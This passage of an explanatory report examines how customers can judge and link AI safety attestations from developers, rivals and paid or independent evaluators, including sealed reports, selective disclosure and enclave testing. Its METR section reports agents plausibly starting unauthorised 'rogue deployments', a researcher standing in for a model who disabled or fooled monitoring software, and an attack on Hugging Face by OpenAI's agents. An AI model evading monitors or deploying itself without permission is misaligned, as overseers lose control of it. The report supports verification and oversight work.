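The last column is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. A praises M in most cases, so its praise is weak evidence. If B competes with A, it rarely praises an unsafe M, so its praise is strong evidence. If the two have a deal, B's report is almost no evidence, and a customer who doesn't know about the deal will greatly overestimate its strength.

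OpenAI's launch material for GPT-6 Astra includes a table that ranks Anthropic models above Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, when the models may use tools. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to leave that row out, so including it is good evidence that OpenAI didn't think it could credibly dispute the ranking. The row is also an independent measurement if OpenAI ran the test itself, but if OpenAI copied Anthropic's published scores, it was only accepting a rival's claim.

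The 2025 exercise produced several more findings that favored a competitor. Anthropic reported that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI checked its grader's mistakes by hand and told readers that those mistakes had made Claude look worse than it was. That correction is especially persuasive because OpenAI could have published the scores without it and nobody outside the company would have known.

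However, each company knew that the other's upcoming report would cover its models, so some of the praise may have been courtesy. An issuer can also concede a minor point to seem fair about a major one, so customers should consider how much a concession hurts the issuer. An unfavorable ranking on academic questions probably hurts OpenAI less than a finding that a rival's model is safer for hospitals.

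The same reasoning applies to criticism. A reported that its own model, M, gave unsafe answers in 20 of 200 runs. Because that admission is against A's interest, a customer can treat 10% as a minimum for that version of M under those conditions, allowing for chance variation. B gains if M looks unsafe, so its test, which found a rate of 21%, needs to be re-run.

### Are independent evaluators more reliable than rivals?

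Government institutes and non-profits don't sell competing models, so they wouldn't gain customers from a bad result. In late 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes ran separate but complementary tests on OpenAI's o1 before its release and, according to NIST, shared their findings with OpenAI first. Both institutes had access for only a limited period, though, the same problem SecureBio had with Astra.

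An outside evaluator can get access that a developer would be unlikely to give a competitor. In a 2026 pilot described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received private information about how each company used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

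A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR said the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's written reasoning.

The pilot put the same questions to four competitors, which makes reports by different issuers much easier to compare. But METR's main conclusions are about the companies as a group, so a customer choosing between the four learns little from them. Reporting on them as a group may have made it easier for rivals to take part, since none could use the findings in its advertising.

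#### What evaluators depend on

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, and it also uses the models for its own research and engineering. METR has disclosed that this creates an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies". According to NPR, METR shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

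Curi reports, for example, that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. Critics have also pointed to some evaluators' ties to the effective altruism movement. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

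METR's November assessment shows how dependence on a company limits what readers can check. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

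Commercial evaluators can have larger conflicts of interest. Anthropic chose Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first evaluator with employee-like access. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in the press releases. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would ban such evaluators from working inside two AI companies at once. A ban would protect trade secrets but make it harder for one evaluator to compare several companies.

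#### A simulation of evaluator capture

An evaluator can do harm without falsifying results. Dave and colleagues simulated what they call evaluator capture, in which the evaluator becomes a business paid by the developers it ranks. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model in each round, up to ten in the runs with language models, and the evaluator published the best score. Paying developers also got early information about how new tests would be scored.

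The researchers compared this with an ordinary evaluator in two pairs of runs in which language models made the developers' decisions. With the paid evaluator, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction grew by 0.011 in one pair and 0.008 in the other. Two pairs can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size. The results also conflicted on whether the paid evaluator would concentrate the market in fewer companies. Concentration fell in both pairs but tended to rise in a larger set of runs in which decisions followed fixed rules.

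In the simulation, the evaluator always scored honestly, but the record became less accurate because the evaluator sold extra attempts and early information. A rule that only forbids false reports would not prevent this. The simulation doesn't apply to evaluators like METR that charge no fees, and it doesn't model an evaluator that softens its conclusions to keep a client.

#### Reducing the dependence

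*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even an independent auditor may believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same company, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that an evaluator's pay should never depend on the result.

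Strict versions of these rules would exclude many of the people who can do the work. NPR quotes one estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. A long waiting period might leave M with testers who have no conflicts but little experience. It would probably be better to ban the most serious conflicts, such as pay that depends on the result, and require disclosure of the rest.

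C should disclose in the signed attestation who chose it, who paid, what free services it received, how many days of access it had and what other business it does with A. A customer's software could then distinguish evaluators that A selected and paid from those drawn at random, and weight their reports differently.

Customers can also combine attestations from issuers whose interests differ. B benefits if M looks bad, while C needs A's goodwill for its next test. If C repeated the test on M with the current filter and also found about 42 unsafe answers, C would be reporting against its own interest, and A could no longer dismiss the 21% as an attack by a competitor.

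## Can reports be linked without disclosing what is in them?

Issuers often have good reasons to keep part of a report private. A may have ordered tests on a model that it hasn't announced, and it regards its system prompt and filters as trade secrets. C's test questions become much less useful if A sees them, because A could train M on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. A report that explains exactly how to get around M's safeguards would help attackers until A fixes them.

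Issuers can still link reports like these, because a link needs only a digest. But a digest can reveal a short text, and readers may want proof of something the issuer wants to hide.

### Sealing a report

Suppose C finds a serious weakness in M in late April and wants to give A until July to fix it. C can prove later that it had the finding by 1 May if it publishes a commitment, as the AI judges in Pardasani and Singh's design do with their scores. C joins its finished report, m, to a long random value, r, puts the digest c = H(r ‖ m) in a signed attestation, and registers the attestation in the log. In July it publishes m and r, and anyone can check them against c. In the meantime B can cite c, so a customer who has B's report can learn that C's sealed report exists.

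C needs the random value because many results are easy to guess. A score from 0% to 100% with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values. If C published the bare digest of its score, a rival could hash all 1,001 on a laptop in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics* describes the same attack on a person's age and requires a random value of at least 128 bits. The rival would then have up to 1,001 × 2¹²⁸ combinations to try, which is not feasible. A long report needs the random value too if it follows a public template and only the score is unknown.

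C must keep both r and the exact text. Abak's protocol avoids accidental changes by putting every record into one standard form before hashing it. C could also cheat by sealing two reports, one with 12% and one with 21%, and opening whichever suits it in July. The log would contain both commitments, so readers should insist that C open both.

According to Birkholz and colleagues, SCITT lets an issuer keep a sensitive statement private by signing its digest instead of the statement itself. C should add the random value to the text before hashing it.

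Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, after its model Claude Mythos Preview found many software vulnerabilities. It published digests of the details of those not yet fixed and promised to reveal the details once a fix was in place.

### Revealing one field

C may want to show a customer its result but not its prompts. It can do this by building a Merkle tree, like the log's, over the fields of its report. Suppose the report has eight fields and the seventh is "unsafe answers: 24". C gives each field its own random value and computes

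hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ nameᵢ ‖ valueᵢ)

It then combines the eight digests into a root and signs the root. To reveal the seventh field, C sends its name, its value, r₇ and the digests h₈, h₅₆ and h₁₋₄. The customer recomputes the root and checks C's signature. This shows that the 24 belongs to the report C signed, without revealing anything about the contents of the other fields.

The digest has to cover the field's name as well as its value, or C could present its number of crashed runs as its number of unsafe answers. Each field also needs its own random value. If the fields shared one, C would reveal it along with the seventh field, and the customer could use it to check guesses about the eighth field against that field's digest, which is part of the proof.

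*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, an IETF standard published in November 2025, uses a list instead of a tree. The signed document contains a digest for each hidden field, and whoever presents the document adds the text and random value of each field they want to disclose. A list is simpler for eight fields, but a tree is better if C seals each of its 200 answers separately, because the proof for one answer needs only eight digests.

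Separate seals also make spot checks possible. Suppose C wrongly graded 18 unsafe answers as safe, and so reported 24 unsafe answers instead of 42. After C has signed the root, D picks 20 of the 176 supposedly safe answers at random and C reveals them. D has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the 18 misgraded answers, and the 156 answers that D didn't pick stay private.

Selective disclosure can also mislead, because whoever presents the report chooses what to show. If C made every field hideable, A's sales department could show customers that C had tested M on time and hide the result. Under the IETF standard, the issuer decides which fields can be hidden, so C should keep the result and the test conditions readable and allow only the prompts and answers to be hidden.

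### Testing inside an enclave

Sealing C's prompts hides them from readers, but A still sees them if C sends them to A's servers. An enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, can hide them from A as well. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it, and provides hardware attestation of the software inside.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, published a design that would work like this for A and C:

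1. The enclave starts from published software and generates a pair of keys. The chip signs a digest of the software together with the new public key.
2. A and C each check the chip's signature and compare the digest with that of the software they agreed on.
3. A encrypts M's weights so that only the enclave can decrypt them. C does the same with its prompts and scoring program.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, computes the digests of the model and the test, and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
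5. The enclave releases a single overall result, in a signed record that also contains the digests of the model and the test. It publishes this record in a log.

C can then cite the record in its own attestation. If B runs the same secret test in another enclave, both records will contain the same digest of the test, so a customer can tell without reading the prompts that B and C used the same ones.

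Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and measured its costs on a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks of 500 prompts each. Their enclave could use only ordinary processors, not the GPUs that AI models usually run on.

| | Enclave | Same processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
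| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's summary gives the second figure as 21.7, but that ratio fits the cores without an enclave.) If each of C's 200 runs used 500 tokens, the test would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Nearly all the delay comes from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave slowed the cores by only a tenth. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory, so their results apply to the compressed copy. They expected an enclave with a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use, but they didn't build one.

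#### A pilot with a commercial model

Trask and colleagues have since used a GPU enclave to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

In this design, both sides must approve all the code before the enclave runs it. Either side can black out lines that contain trade secrets, but the hidden lines may only call functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The side that starts the enclave has no special power except the ability to switch it off.

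The researchers took their figure of less than 5% extra computation from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the chips. They didn't measure it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing power.

The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. In theory, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. But here Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the hardware attestation. Some of its model code was also proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confine it to approved functions. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them. The arrangement probably protected the prompts better than a contract alone would have, but Google could still have interfered with the test.

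#### What an enclave can't guarantee

Security researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, some of which require physical access to the machine. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes an enclave in which regulators could monitor AI agents. It reports that hardware attestation added less than 1% to the running time, but excludes physical attacks from its analysis. Physical attacks are a concern if A owns the building that houses the machine, and a greater concern between governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that countries could use enclaves to test each other's models, but warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

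A and C could repeat the test on enclaves from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) notes that hardware attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rules processed an unaltered input, but not that the evaluation was correct. If the enclave releases only a total, nobody can regrade the answers. C should have the enclave also release the root of a tree over the answers, and let someone C trusts spot-check them.

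### What could zero-knowledge proofs add?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check that a calculation gave a certain result without seeing its secret inputs. A could prove that the model with digest R produced a certain set of answers without revealing the weights. Readers would not have to trust a chip's manufacturer. But whoever computes the proof needs all the inputs, so A would have to see C's prompts. Methods that compute on encrypted data could hide the prompts from A, but Bicakci describes them as several orders of magnitude away from being practical for large language models.

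The proofs are also slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof was 183 kB, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. At that rate, 200 proofs would take nearly 22 hours, and leading models are much larger. The paper's method needs only milliseconds, but its proofs contain some of the model's weights, which A would not want to publish.

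*NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by layer, so that many machines can prove different layers at once. It reports proofs of about 6.9 kB per layer, but only for models up to 768 numbers wide, which is small for a language model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) would prove how a developer trained a model, and estimates the time this would take for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The estimate adds up timings of separate operations on synthetic data rather than measuring a complete training run. For models with tens of billions of parameters, Bicakci still considers zero-knowledge proofs "computationally prohibitive".

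Much smaller proofs are practical now. C could prove that the count in its sealed report is below 30 without revealing the count, because this calculation doesn't involve the model. But the proof would only cover the number C wrote down, which could be wrong.

### What log entries reveal about sealed reports

A sealed report's header still shows its issuer and subject, and readers can see roughly when each entry arrived. Suppose A is secretly developing a new model, N. If C, which works mostly for A, registers three sealed reports on an unknown subject in August, B can guess that A is about to launch something and may bring forward its own launch. Birkholz and colleagues warn that comparing a log with related databases could reveal the order in which producers built, signed and uploaded their products.

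A can hide N's name by giving its testers a placeholder to use as the subject, such as the digest of N's identifier joined to a random value. The reports stay linked to each other, and at launch A or any of the testers can reveal which model the placeholder stood for. But the placeholder doesn't hide C's name or the dates.

SCITT lets an operator register many attestations together, so the operator could hide the exact dates by collecting a month's entries and adding them all at once in random order. B would then learn only that C had reported something in August. But omissions would take longer to detect. D's report on M was due on 1 June. If the next batch came out on 30 June, customers could not tell until then whether D had missed its deadline, and A could sell M for four more weeks. C would also have to wait for its receipt, and if the operator lost or suppressed the report during that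 time, C would have no proof that it had submitted one. The operator should therefore give C a signed promise to register the report, as web certificate logs do.

A batch also hides little if it contains only C's entries. To avoid this, each issuer could register one sealed entry a week, even with nothing to report. Issuers would have to open the empty entries later so that readers could distinguish them from withheld reports.

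Using batches only for unreleased models would be sensible. M is already on sale, so A has little need to hide that others are testing it, and A's customers need to know promptly if a report is missing. For N, a regulator could receive each entry immediately and check the deadlines privately.

### Reports that stay sealed

C may never open its report. It might lose the random value, or A might persuade it to keep quiet. Readers then can't tell whether the commitment hides a trivial bug or a dangerous failure. Anthropic's promise about software vulnerabilities has the same weakness, since the company itself opens the commitments, and only after somebody else has fixed the software.

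An agreed opening date helps. If C's attestation gives the date as 1 July, readers can treat the report as missing if it is still sealed on 2 July. The date should not depend on A finishing its fix, because A could otherwise keep the report sealed by never finishing. C could be allowed to postpone once, with a signed reason.

C can also deposit the report and the random value with a regulator. The regulator should immediately check that they match the commitment, because otherwise C could deposit a blank page. On the agreed date, the regulator can open the report without C's help. EU law has a similar provision. The AI Act, as Duddu and colleagues quote it, requires authorities that supervise a test in a "regulatory sandbox" to provide written proof of the activities and an exit report with the results. But the Act also requires them to protect trade secrets, and A could cite that duty to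 keep the results from customers.

C could avoid relying on one regulator by encrypting the report and dividing the key among five parties, so that any three of them can open it. Three of them could also open it too early, so C would have to choose the five carefully.

This works only if somebody acts when the date passes. Customers could refuse to renew their contracts for M while a report on it is overdue, but that would punish A even if C was refusing to open it. A fairer rule would penalise whoever holds the random value. C could pay a sum into a neutral account when it seals the report, and lose the money if it misses the date. The sum would have to be larger than anything A might pay C to stay silent.
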